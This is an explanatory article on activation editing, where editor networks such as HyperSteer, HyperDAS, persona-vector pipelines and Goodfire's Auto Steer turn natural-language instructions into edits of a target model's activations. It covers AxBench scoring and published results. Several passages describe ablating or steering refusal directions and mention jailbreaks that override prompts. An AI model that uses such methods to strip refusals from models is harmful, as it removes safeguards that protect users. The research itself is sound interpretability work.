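# Models that edit another network's activations from natural-language instructions

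## What it means for one model to edit another's activations

Activation editing controls a neural network by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. At first, researchers prepared these edits themselves, one behavior at a time. In a newer form of the technique, a second AI system, called the editor, turns an instruction in ordinary language into an edit to the first network, called the target model.

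Suppose a person asks a target model how to sort a list of numbers, and separately tells an editor model to "answer as a C programmer would". Only the editor receives this instruction. It produces a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which software adds to the target model's internal state while the model works on the sorting question. The target model would probably have described sorting in plain prose, but with the vector added, its answer might discuss arrays, loops and pointers, or consist of C code. Once the software stops adding the vector, the target model is the same as before. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain its editor.

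A prompt could carry the same instruction, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may stop following it, a user can override it with a jailbreak, and it can't be adjusted to make a behavior slightly stronger or weaker. An edit can be adjusted this way, and because it changes the computation directly, it also tests what that part of the computation does.

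Researchers can edit a model's activations only if they can run its weights on hardware they control, so Sun and colleagues, like most others in this field, work on openly released models such as Google's Gemma 2.

### Inside the target model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that one layer computes for one token. Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. A question of twenty tokens therefore produces 640 activations before the model starts to answer.

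A layer does not overwrite the vector that reaches it. It computes an update and adds it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + update

The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer's update comes partly from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and partly from a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

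This design makes editing easy. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector from outside can be added the same way, and later layers process it as if an earlier layer had written it. Attention then spreads its effect to the tokens that follow. The effect may not last, because later layers can partly compensate for the change. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) gives this as its reason for editing at every layer instead of one.

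The usual explanation for why a particular vector should mean "C programming" is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode many concepts as directions, so that moving an activation along a direction adds more of the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on word vectors, and then to work on image generators in 2016. There, researchers took the average internal vector of pictures with some attribute, subtracted the average for pictures without it, and used the difference to steer what the generator drew. Steering vectors for language models followed in 2022. The hypothesis is a working assumption, and some newer editors get better results by dropping parts of it.

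### Steering, ablation and patching

An activation of three numbers, h = (2, 1, −1), and a direction of length 1, r = (0, 1, 0), are enough to show the basic operations. The amount of r already in h is the dot product h · r, which is 1.

**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction r to the activation h. With a strength of 3, the result is h + 3r = (2, 4, −1). The added vector, 3r, is called the steering vector.

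**Ablation** removes whatever amount of the direction is there: h − (h · r)r = (2, 0, −1).

**Patching** replaces h with the activation from a run on a different input. If that run produced (0, 5, 2) at the same layer, the patched activation is (0, 5, 2).

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever it contained before, while the change made by ablation depends on the contents. If the middle number were already 0, ablation would change nothing. There are also mixed forms, such as clamping, which sets the amount of a direction to a fixed value. Clamping to 3 gives (2, 3, −1) whatever the middle number was. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also describes a one-sided ablation that subtracts the direction only where its amount is positive. This turns (2, 1, −1) into (2, 0, −1) but leaves (2, −1, −1) unchanged.

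Researchers use steering and ablation to test different claims. If adding a direction (steering) makes the target model refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to produce refusal. If removing it (ablation) stops refusals that would otherwise occur, those refusals depended on it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) therefore defines success separately for each. Steering is tested on prompts that do not normally bring out the behavior, and it succeeds if the answer shows the behavior and stays coherent. Ablation succeeds if the answer is coherent and no longer shows the behavior.

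Patching copies an activation from one run into another, so it needs no direction. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then replaces the activation at "France" with the one at "Italy" at one layer. If the model now answers "Rome", the activation at that layer and token carried the information about the country. It may have carried other information too. In the toy example, the patch replaced all three numbers, while steering and ablation changed only the middle one.

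### Five choices, and four kinds of editor

Any editor, or the people who set it up, must decide what the instruction means, which layer and tokens to change, what kind of change to make, and how strong to make it, then check whether the edit worked.

A natural-language instruction can be ambiguous about what the edit should do. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave their editor the concept "punctuation and formatting markers in the text" and gave the target model a request for tips on eco-friendly holidays. The concept could mean using more punctuation or talking about punctuation. The edited answer did some of both, putting words in bold throughout the tips and recommending commas, and the model that judged it gave half marks for the concept. "Answer as a C programmer would" is at least as ambiguous, since it could mean writing code, using a programmer's vocabulary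 or being terse.

Where an edit is made matters a great deal for some methods. The simplest method that Wu and colleagues tested, which uses the difference between two average activations as its direction, scored about half as well at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B as at layer 20. Jin and colleagues' editor was less sensitive to layer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it did about equally well at layers 10 and 20 and somewhat worse at layer 15. Sun and colleagues edit every token, and suggest that more selective edits might reduce side effects, meaning unrequested changes in behavior. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* supports that suggestion. Its method edits only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and in all six of the paper's main comparisons it beat comparable vectors applied to every token.

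Edits most often go wrong because their strength is set badly. Wu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" while asking it to explain natural selection. At a strength of 0.2, the answer explained natural selection and the judge found no trace of the concept. At 1.0, the answer described a meadow of bright birds before it discussed evolution. At 1.2, it described something like a picnic and didn't mention natural selection. The useful range was narrow, and it differs from concept to concept, so researchers usually find it by trying many values. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tried twenty strengths with twenty answers at each, a total of 400 answers to set the strength for a single direction and its label.

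The four kinds of editor differ mainly in how they settle these choices.

- Pipelines that turn a description into a direction take the meaning from examples or labels. A language model writes answers that show the behavior and answers that do not, or a search finds an SAE feature with a matching label. (A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that breaks activations down into many directions, its features, which usually carry short text labels.) People or an automatic sweep then choose the layer and strength.
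- Networks trained to write the edit learn what instructions mean from thousands of pairs of instructions and suitable answers. They can then handle a new instruction without fresh examples. Their builders normally fix the layer before training.
- Some editors begin as readers: models that describe activations in words, or answer questions about them. Run in reverse, such a system starts from the description or answer that a person wants and works back to an activation that fits it.
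- Agents are language models with access to tools. An agent can pick a layer, apply an edit, inspect the output and try again, so one system may make all five choices, including the verdict on its own work.

### The AxBench score

Much of the field relies on AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, for that verdict. Its main set contains 500 short concept descriptions taken from the labels of SAE features. One is "C/C++ programming syntax elements such as data types, function definitions, and variable declarations"; others concern rental services or legal terms. For each concept, the target model answers ten everyday requests with the edit applied. The requests usually have nothing to do with the concept, so the answers can read oddly. In the training data, for example, a question about Christmas colors is paired with the concept "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects",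 and the answer links the reds to anthocyanins and the greens to chlorophyll.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2. The concept mark, C, measures how clearly the concept appears. The instruction mark, I, measures whether the answer is on the topic of the request, not whether it is correct. The fluency mark, F, measures how naturally the answer reads. Wu and colleagues use a separate prompt for each mark because, with a single combined prompt, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the request. They added fluency because disconnected words related to the concept and the request can otherwise receive marks. If a method has a strength setting, they choose it using half of the ten requests and compute the score on the other half.

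The score for one answer is the harmonic mean of its marks:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any mark is 0

Marks of (2, 2, 1) give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Marks of (2, 0, 2) give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. Only five scores are possible:

| Marks, in any order | AxBench score | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
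| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any set with a 0 | 0 | up to 1.33 |

Jin and colleagues print two answers that show how steep the drop is. The concept was "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", and the request was for advice on looking after a wooden table. Their edited model numbered the steps and gave intervals in months and humidity in percentages. It received marks of 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. The same model with the instruction in its prompt gave sensible advice and compared the care of wood to "a number's precise digits". The judge did not accept the comparison as showing the concept and gave marks of 0, 2 and 1, for a score of 0.

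The published figure for a method is the ordinary average of these scores over all requests and concepts. Scoring each answer before averaging can give a different result from averaging the marks first. Suppose one answer shows the concept but ignores the request, with marks of (2, 0, 2), and another follows the request without showing the concept, with marks of (0, 2, 2). Each scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the marks first would give (1, 1, 2), which scores 1.2.

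An average near 1 is therefore ambiguous. It could come from a hundred answers that all earned marks of (1, 1, 1), or from fifty perfect answers and fifty complete failures. An average below 1 means that some answers failed completely, because the lowest score above 0 is 1. If the average is 0.75, for example, at least a quarter of the answers scored 0.

On Gemma-2-2B, between 11% and 19% of the answers from Jin and colleagues' editor must have scored 0 for held-out concepts, meaning instructions it never saw in training. This range follows from the mean score of 1.015 and the standard deviation of 0.495, over about a thousand answers. Let q be the share of answers that scored above 0. Each of their scores s lies between 1 and 2, so (s − 1)(s − 2) is never positive. Summing that expression over those answers and substituting the published mean and standard deviation gives q ≤ 0.885. None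 of the scores falls between 1.2 and 1.5, so (s − 1.2)(s − 1.5) is never negative, and the same step gives q ≥ 0.814.

Target models score above 0 even without editing. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured unedited Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 50 concepts and found average scores between 0.159 and 0.169, presumably because ordinary answers sometimes contain the concept. A method that scores 0.2 is therefore very little better than no editing.

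Failures also cluster by concept. One version of the method in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 0.758 over 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, but seven of those concepts scored 0.00. Two of the seven were about mathematics and five were about code. One of the code concepts, "code-related constructs and functions in programming languages", is close to the instruction to answer as a C programmer would.

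## Turning a description into a direction with generated examples or labelled features

The simplest editors need no training of their own. A language model turns the instruction into examples, the target model processes them, and a fixed formula converts the resulting activations into an edit. Several groups have built such editors for personality traits, following the persona vectors pipeline that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

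### The persona-vectors pipeline

The pipeline starts from a short description of a trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used it to make vectors for ten traits and describe how it works:

1. A large language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100.
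2. The target model answers twenty of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while software records its residual stream.
3. Software averages the activations from each group of answers and subtracts one average from the other: persona vector = mean with the trait − mean without it.
4. While the target model answers the other twenty questions, software adds the vector, multiplied by a strength, at one layer. A negative strength pushes away from the trait.
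5. A judge model scores those answers with the rubric.

The prompts ask for the trait directly. For "impolite", *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) gives the example "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy." The target model does not always comply, so Wu and Henriksson kept an answer only if a judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence.

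Both groups of answers are for the same questions, so whatever they have in common, such as the topic, mostly cancels in the subtraction. If the average is (5, 2, 7) with the trait and (1, 2, 6) without it, the vector is (4, 0, 1), with a 0 in the middle because the averages match there. Any other difference between the groups stays in the vector, so if impolite answers also tend to be short, the vector will push towards short answers too.

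The pipeline is practical to run many times. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used 400 answers from a small Llama model, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from a list of 240 traits. The model that writes the prompts can also be small. Feng and colleagues' vectors scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a Qwen model with about a billion parameters did. A simple prompt scored 8.39.

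How much control a vector gives depends on the trait. These are the judge's scores at four strengths for five of Feng and colleagues' ten traits:

| Trait | −1 | 0 (no edit) | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

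The target model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability. Steering at any strength barely made it self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its safety training. Judges from Anthropic and Google gave similar scores, so the pattern is not specific to one judge.

The choice of layer mattered as much as the trait. At a strength of 1, steering at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B produced an average score of 71.4 over the ten traits. Steering at layers 5, 10, 15 and 25 produced averages between 50.5 and 56.9, not far above the unedited model's score of about 49. The score for carelessness fell from 84.4 at layer 20 to 17.5 at layer 25. Someone who ran the pipeline at the wrong layer could easily conclude that the model had no direction for carelessness.

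Once the vectors exist, a language model can also choose among them. In another system by Feng and colleagues, the target model chooses the edits to its own activations. It reads a character description and the latest message, then predicts a strength between −2 and 2 for each personality dimension. Software drops the dimensions with weak strengths and adds up the vectors for the rest. In one scenario, where an overworked food-truck owner is invited to weekly meetups, the unedited model thanked the sender and politely weighed the offer, while the steered model began "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complained of being swamped.

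The rubric scores measure only whether the trait appears, so Wu and Henriksson also checked the quality of the rest of the answer. They steered three models on school questions in science and English, and a separate judge, GPT-5.2, marked the answers from 0 to 1. Steering Qwen3-4B towards humor lowered its average mark by 0.42. Steering it towards "serious", "factual" or the opposites of the other five traits also lowered its marks. The faults included invented evidence and contradictions. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant change. Wu and Henriksson used the middle layer and a strength of 2 for every model and trait, without rescaling the vectors, so the steering may have been too strong for the smaller model. Even so, a person who types "be factual" and accepts the default settings would get the worse answers.

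### Auto Steer

An edit made of labelled SAE features is easier to inspect than a persona vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers what else the vector will affect. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built Auto Steer on this idea and launched it in December 2024 as part of Ember, a hosted service for editing two Llama models. The user supplied only a short description, such as "be funny" or "answer like a lawyer", which are examples from *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post about an early test of the tool.

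According to *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), Auto Steer then generated examples that showed the behavior and examples that did not. It looked for SAE features that distinguished the two sets, optimized a value for each feature, and returned a short list of feature numbers and values.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also describe the common method of comparing features on contrasting examples. It resembles the persona-vectors pipeline up to the point where the activations are averaged. A persona vector keeps the whole difference between the two groups, while the SAE version keeps only the part that a few features account for.

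The list still has to become a change to an activation. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the amount of that feature present, plus an error term for whatever the SAE missed. In Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the software changes the amounts, leaves the error term alone and puts the result back into the model. If feature i has direction dᵢ and its amount goes from aᵢ to bᵢ, then:

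change to the activation = (b₁ − a₁)d₁ + (b₂ − a₂)d₂ + …

The edit is a steering vector built from a few labelled features. If the software clamps the features, the vector differs from token to token because the features' original activations differ.

Ember could also turn a description into a condition for the edit. Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows how to make a model funny only while it is talking like a pirate, and how to stop the answer if the pirate features become too active.

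Auto Steer is no longer a current product. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 article listing its SAE demo and API as deprecated. The company now promotes Silico, which Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as an agent that plans and runs experiments, with access on request. Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember, so others could build something similar to Auto Steer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has a steering API, but users have to find the right features themselves and enter their numbers.

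### What Auto Steer did to exam answers

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer while it was still available. They wrote 14 instructions, ranging from "funny" and "concise and direct" to "misleading and ambiguous", and combined each with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, using three questions from each of its 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered them with step-by-step reasoning under four conditions: no instruction, the instruction in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both together. This produced 9,576 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the requested behavior and for coherence.

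| | No instruction | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behavior than prompting did, but its answers were much worse. On the smaller model, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points and coherence fell by more than half.

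The behavior averages combine instructions with very different starting scores. Exam answers are already professional in tone, so with no instruction both models scored 4.9 for "professional", but only 1.0 for "humorous". Auto Steer often raised low starting scores to between 4 and 5, but the instructions that started low also reduced accuracy and coherence the most. On the 8B model, "humorous" cut accuracy to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4, and "emotional" cut them to 33.3% and 1.8. "Educational and accessible" gave the 8B model its lowest accuracy, 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. The 70B model's lowest was 36.3%, with "motivational". "Concise", "diplomatic" and "persuasive" each lowered the 8B model's accuracy by only a few points.

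Some of the lost accuracy comes from missing answer tags, because Sprejer and colleagues marked responses without the expected tag as wrong. They found that missing tags tended to occur with incoherent text, so more lenient scoring would probably not add many correct answers.

Auto Steer's lead on behavior may be due more to weak prompts than to effective edits. On the 70B model, putting the instruction in the prompt raised the behavior score by only 0.02 over no instruction. A model of that size can be funny when asked, so a more forceful prompt would probably have scored higher.

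The test also used only one strength, Goodfire's default. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker edit might have kept more accuracy, but the usable range may have been narrow. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, recalls that users of the old Ember demo had to find a "sweet spot" between no effect and gibberish. He explains that models often arrange related concepts along curves. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, so a straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle, which doesn't correspond to any day.

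*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported similar damage before Auto Steer. It amplified refusal in Phi-3 Mini and found that the model's general performance fell. In at least some of those tests, the model never refused a benchmark question, so extra refusals could not explain the loss there.

### Why a feature's label can mislead an editor

Instead of using examples, an editor can search for a feature whose label matches the instruction. Ember also offered this kind of search. The practice builds on work on single neurons. Researchers had been changing the output of translation models through small sets of neurons since 2019, and in 2023 OpenAI researchers used a language model to write descriptions of neurons. In September 2024, Goodfire released a chat interface for Llama-3-8B that let users turn labelled SAE features up or down and see how the answers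 changed.

Goodfire produced its labels by showing Claude passages on which a feature was active and asking what they had in common. It checked a label by having a language model use it to pick out a passage that activated the feature from passages that did not. Both steps concern what the feature detects, not what happens when someone turns it up. Goodfire noted that labelling often failed for the most influential features, because many of them are active on punctuation or special tokens. Claude tended to describe the punctuation mark and miss the contextual information the model had stored there.

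*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows the difference with two features. One is strongly active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other feature promotes the word "hair". Turning it up by a suitable amount led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, although the feature was not active on "hair" in the input.

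Their output score measures this second kind of role. First, they project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the twenty tokens the feature should promote. Then they turn the feature up strongly while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of those twenty tokens. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary, they compute:

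(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is this value with the feature turned up minus the value without the edit. It is close to 1 if the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain. It was 0.81 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" one. A matching input score is the share of tokens activating the feature that are among its twenty tokens. Few features scored high on both, and even those could produce unintended text. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

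Selecting features by output score improved results on AxBench, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report. They measured that gain against the SAE scores Wu and colleagues had published for Gemma-2-9B, which their own runs without selection already beat. Compared with those runs, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07.

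The selection also changes which instructions count towards the average, because this test pairs each concept with one feature, and rejecting the feature removes the concept. For an editor that has to carry out any instruction it is given, the score is most useful as a warning that the matching feature will not work, but it does not supply a better feature.

*Steering LLMs?* instead replaced the feature labels. Its pipeline runs the target model on Stack Exchange posts that people have tagged with topics such as "baseball", and labels each feature with the tag that best matches the posts that activate it. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. Dropping the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference, which counts against Arad and colleagues' view that what activates a feature is a poor guide to its use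 for steering. But the pipeline kept only its fifty best matches, and tags like "baseball" are easier to act on than typical AxBench concepts, and prompting also improved with them.

Even a good label for one feature can be incomplete. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered several features at once and found a shared role that was hidden when it steered them one at a time, because the untouched features compensated. Similarly, Goodfire found in 2024 that turning up one feature was usually enough to bring out a behavior, but preventing a behavior often meant turning down several near-duplicates. An editor that matches "stop doing X" to a single label may therefore change very little.

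### Predicting how hard to push

Even with the right feature, someone still has to find the strength. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's own weights could predict it. For each feature they found the lowest strength, out of a fixed set, that raised the target model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared it with how crowded the feature was, measured as the average cosine similarity between its direction and its fifty nearest neighbors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles.)

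Crowded features, whose directions were similar to those of other features, needed less strength to steer. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546, where −1 would mean that a more crowded feature always needed less strength. This is probably because pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of the first adds 2 units along the second. Consistent with this, the neighbors of easily steered features pointed towards refusal about 3.4 times as strongly as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer.

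The correlation was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, −0.220 at its strongest, and about zero among the features that responded on Qwen3-8B. Even on Gemma, crowding predicted the order of the features much better than the strength each one needed. An editor could use crowding to decide which features to try first, but would still have to test several strengths.

Khan and colleagues studied only refusal and did not measure side effects. If crowded features are easy to steer because their neighbors move with them, they may also be the most likely to cause unintended changes in behavior.

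## Networks trained to write a steering vector or choose a patch

Computing persona vectors and searching for features must be repeated for each new instruction. A hypernetwork does most of that work during training. Ha, Dai and Le described the idea in 2016 as using the output of one network as a parameter inside another. In activation editing, the output is a steering vector or a choice of what to patch.

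### How HyperSteer writes a vector

HyperSteer is a language model that outputs a vector instead of text. To make it, Sun and colleagues copied the target model, dropped a few of its last layers and attached a small network that turns the copy's final activation into a steering vector. For an instruction s, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", the edit is:

Δ = small network(final activation of the editor after reading s)

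h → h + Δ

Here h is the target model's activation at layer 20, and software adds Δ at every token.

Each training example consists of an instruction, a user prompt x and an answer y, written by GPT-4o-mini, that fits both. The target model processes the prompt and the answer with the vector added, and the loss measures how unlikely it finds the answer:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with Δ added)

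If the next token of the answer is "int" and the edited target model gives "int" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. This is the usual loss for training a language model, but here only the editor's weights change. The error signal passes back through the frozen upper layers of the target model to the vector, and from there into the editor. Nobody specifies what a vector for C programming should look like, so the editor can learn to produce any vector that makes the written answers more likely.

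The training set has about 16,000 instructions, all taken from SAE feature labels, with 72 user prompts for each. That makes roughly 1.15 million examples.

Sun and colleagues built three versions, which differ in what the editor can read:

- **Instruction only.** The editor reads s and nothing else, so it produces the same vector whatever the user asks. The vector has length 1, and a separate step sets its strength.
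- **Instruction plus prompt.** The editor reads s followed by x, as ordinary text.
- **Cross-attention.** The editor reads s, and each of its layers also attends to the target model's own layer-20 activations on x. The vector can therefore depend on how the target model has processed the prompt so far.

The last two versions output a vector of any length, so they set the strength as well as the direction. But for the sample answers they print, Sun and colleagues still multiplied the vectors by whichever factor gave the best overall score.

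### HyperSteer's scores

The table gives AxBench scores for 500 held-out concepts and for 500 training-set concepts tested with new user prompts. The methods in the lower rows need separate training or fitting for each concept, so they have no held-out score. ReFT-r1 trains one steering vector per concept, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.

| Method | 2B, held-out | 2B, seen | 9B, held-out | 9B, seen |
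|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, instruction plus prompt | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.722 | – | 0.777 |
| LoRA | – | 0.641 | – | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | – | 0.178 | – | 0.322 |
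| SAE feature | – | 0.151 | – | 0.191 |

Sun and colleagues' claim that HyperSteer performs on par with prompting holds only for concepts it saw in training, where the cross-attention version scored slightly higher than prompting on both models. On held-out concepts, the test that matters for an editor meant to accept any instruction, it scored about 0.15 lower than prompting on both. Jin and colleagues later closed this gap with an editor that moves activations in several steps, and Yang and colleagues have since included both editors in a broader test of steering methods.

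HyperSteer still did much better than earlier steering vectors on instructions it had never seen. It scored 0.608 on Gemma-2-2B, while ReFT-r1, which was trained separately on each test concept, scored 0.509.

Most of that advance comes from reading the user's prompt. With the instruction alone, HyperSteer scored almost the same as ReFT-r1 on seen concepts for the smaller model, as if it had compressed a library of fixed vectors into one network. Adding the text of the prompt raised the held-out score by 0.107, and replacing that text with the target model's activations raised it by a further 0.128. The version that reads these activations, through cross-attention, can write different "C programming" vectors for a sorting question and a holiday request, whereas a fixed vector has to work equally well for both.

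In this comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers, judged the results, and rewrote each instruction for the prompting baseline to tell the target model explicitly to include the concept. The editor scored lower when Sun and colleagues trained it on Gemma's own answers. They suggest that Gemma's answers may be worse, or that the judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. If the judge does, some of HyperSteer's score comes from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

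### What more training would buy

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of instructions ranging from 10 to the full 16,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of instructions raised the held-out score by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size would need about ten times as many instructions. Sun and colleagues name the data as a key limit. The instructions are only as good as the SAE labels behind them, and few are complex or hard to steer towards.

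Per instruction, though, training gets cheaper as the set grows. One ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 teraFLOPs to train (a teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations). Sun and colleagues measured how much computation HyperSteer needed to reach the same loss on ten of its training concepts, and fitted a curve to the results. For a training set of c instructions:

teraFLOPs per instruction ≈ 88 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034c)

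This equals 666 when c ≈ 284, so training vectors one at a time takes less compute for anyone who needs fewer than that. With several thousand instructions, the compute for each falls to about 88 teraFLOPs, less than a seventh of what a ReFT-r1 vector requires. The curve excludes the resources needed to run the editor. The editor has almost exactly as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, so anyone who runs it needs memory for two models.

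A shallower editor would need less compute, but it generalizes less well. Going from 2 layers to 20 raised the score on seen concepts from 0.707 to 0.733 and on held-out concepts from 0.549 to 0.623. Starting from Gemma's trained weights instead of random ones also helped, mostly on seen concepts, where the score rose from 0.601 to 0.733. These comparisons used ten concepts and one pass through the training data, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

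Another experiment trained the instruction-only version to copy existing ReFT-r1 vectors, without using the written answers. It scored 0.375 on held-out concepts, about the same as the earlier 0.340. A different training objective therefore seems unlikely to make up for an editor's lack of access to the prompt. Even the cross-attention version appears to use little of the prompt, since nearly all the tokens of an instruction attended to the same one or few tokens of the user's prompt.

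### How HyperDAS chooses a patch

HyperSteer is a simplified form of *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier editor that largely the same group designed for a different purpose. HyperDAS takes a concept in words, such as "the country of a city", and looks for where the target model stores it. It then patches part of an activation instead of adding a vector.

Consider a target model that is completing the base prompt "Vienna is in". A second prompt, "I love Paris", supplies the activations to copy and is the donor prompt. HyperDAS then works as follows:

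1. The editor reads "the country of a city" while attending to the target model's activations on both prompts, at every layer.
2. It scores each pairing of a base token with a donor token and picks "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", and "Paris".
3. It outputs a subspace, a set of 128 directions out of the 4,096 dimensions of the activation.
4. Software copies the amounts along those directions from "Paris" to "nna" and leaves the rest of the activation at "nna" alone.

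The target model then completes the sentence with "France". If R is the matrix that reads off the amounts along the chosen directions, the patch is:

h_base → h_base + Rᵀ(R h_donor − R h_base)

Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first holds the language and the second holds the country. Let "nna" be (2, 1, −1) and "Paris" be (0, 5, 2). Patching only the second number from "Paris" into "nna" gives (2, 5, −1), which represents a city in France where people speak German. Patching the whole activation would give (0, 5, 2), which changes the language too.

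To check that the subspace holds only the country, a researcher applies the same patch to "People in Vienna speak". The answer should still be "German". If it changes to "French", the subspace holds the language too.

The subspace depends on the instruction through a reflection. HyperDAS has one set of 128 directions for all instructions. The editor outputs a vector v, and software reflects every direction r in the set:

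r → r − 2 (v · r)/(v · v) v

In the small example, the reflection defined by v = (1, −1, 0) turns the country direction (0, 1, 0) into the language direction (1, 0, 0). Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the directions stay perpendicular.

Under this formula, different instructions can produce only slightly different subspaces. A reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, and at least 127 of the subspace's 128 dimensions can be chosen perpendicular to v. The subspaces for country and language therefore share at least 126 dimensions. If the editor picks the same tokens for both, whatever distinguishes country from language must lie in the remaining two dimensions of each subspace.

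### Results on RAVEL

The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of check into a score. It covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, including country, language and continent, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It tests only facts that the target model already gets right. The Cause score is the percentage of patches that change the intended attribute to the donor's value. The Iso score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

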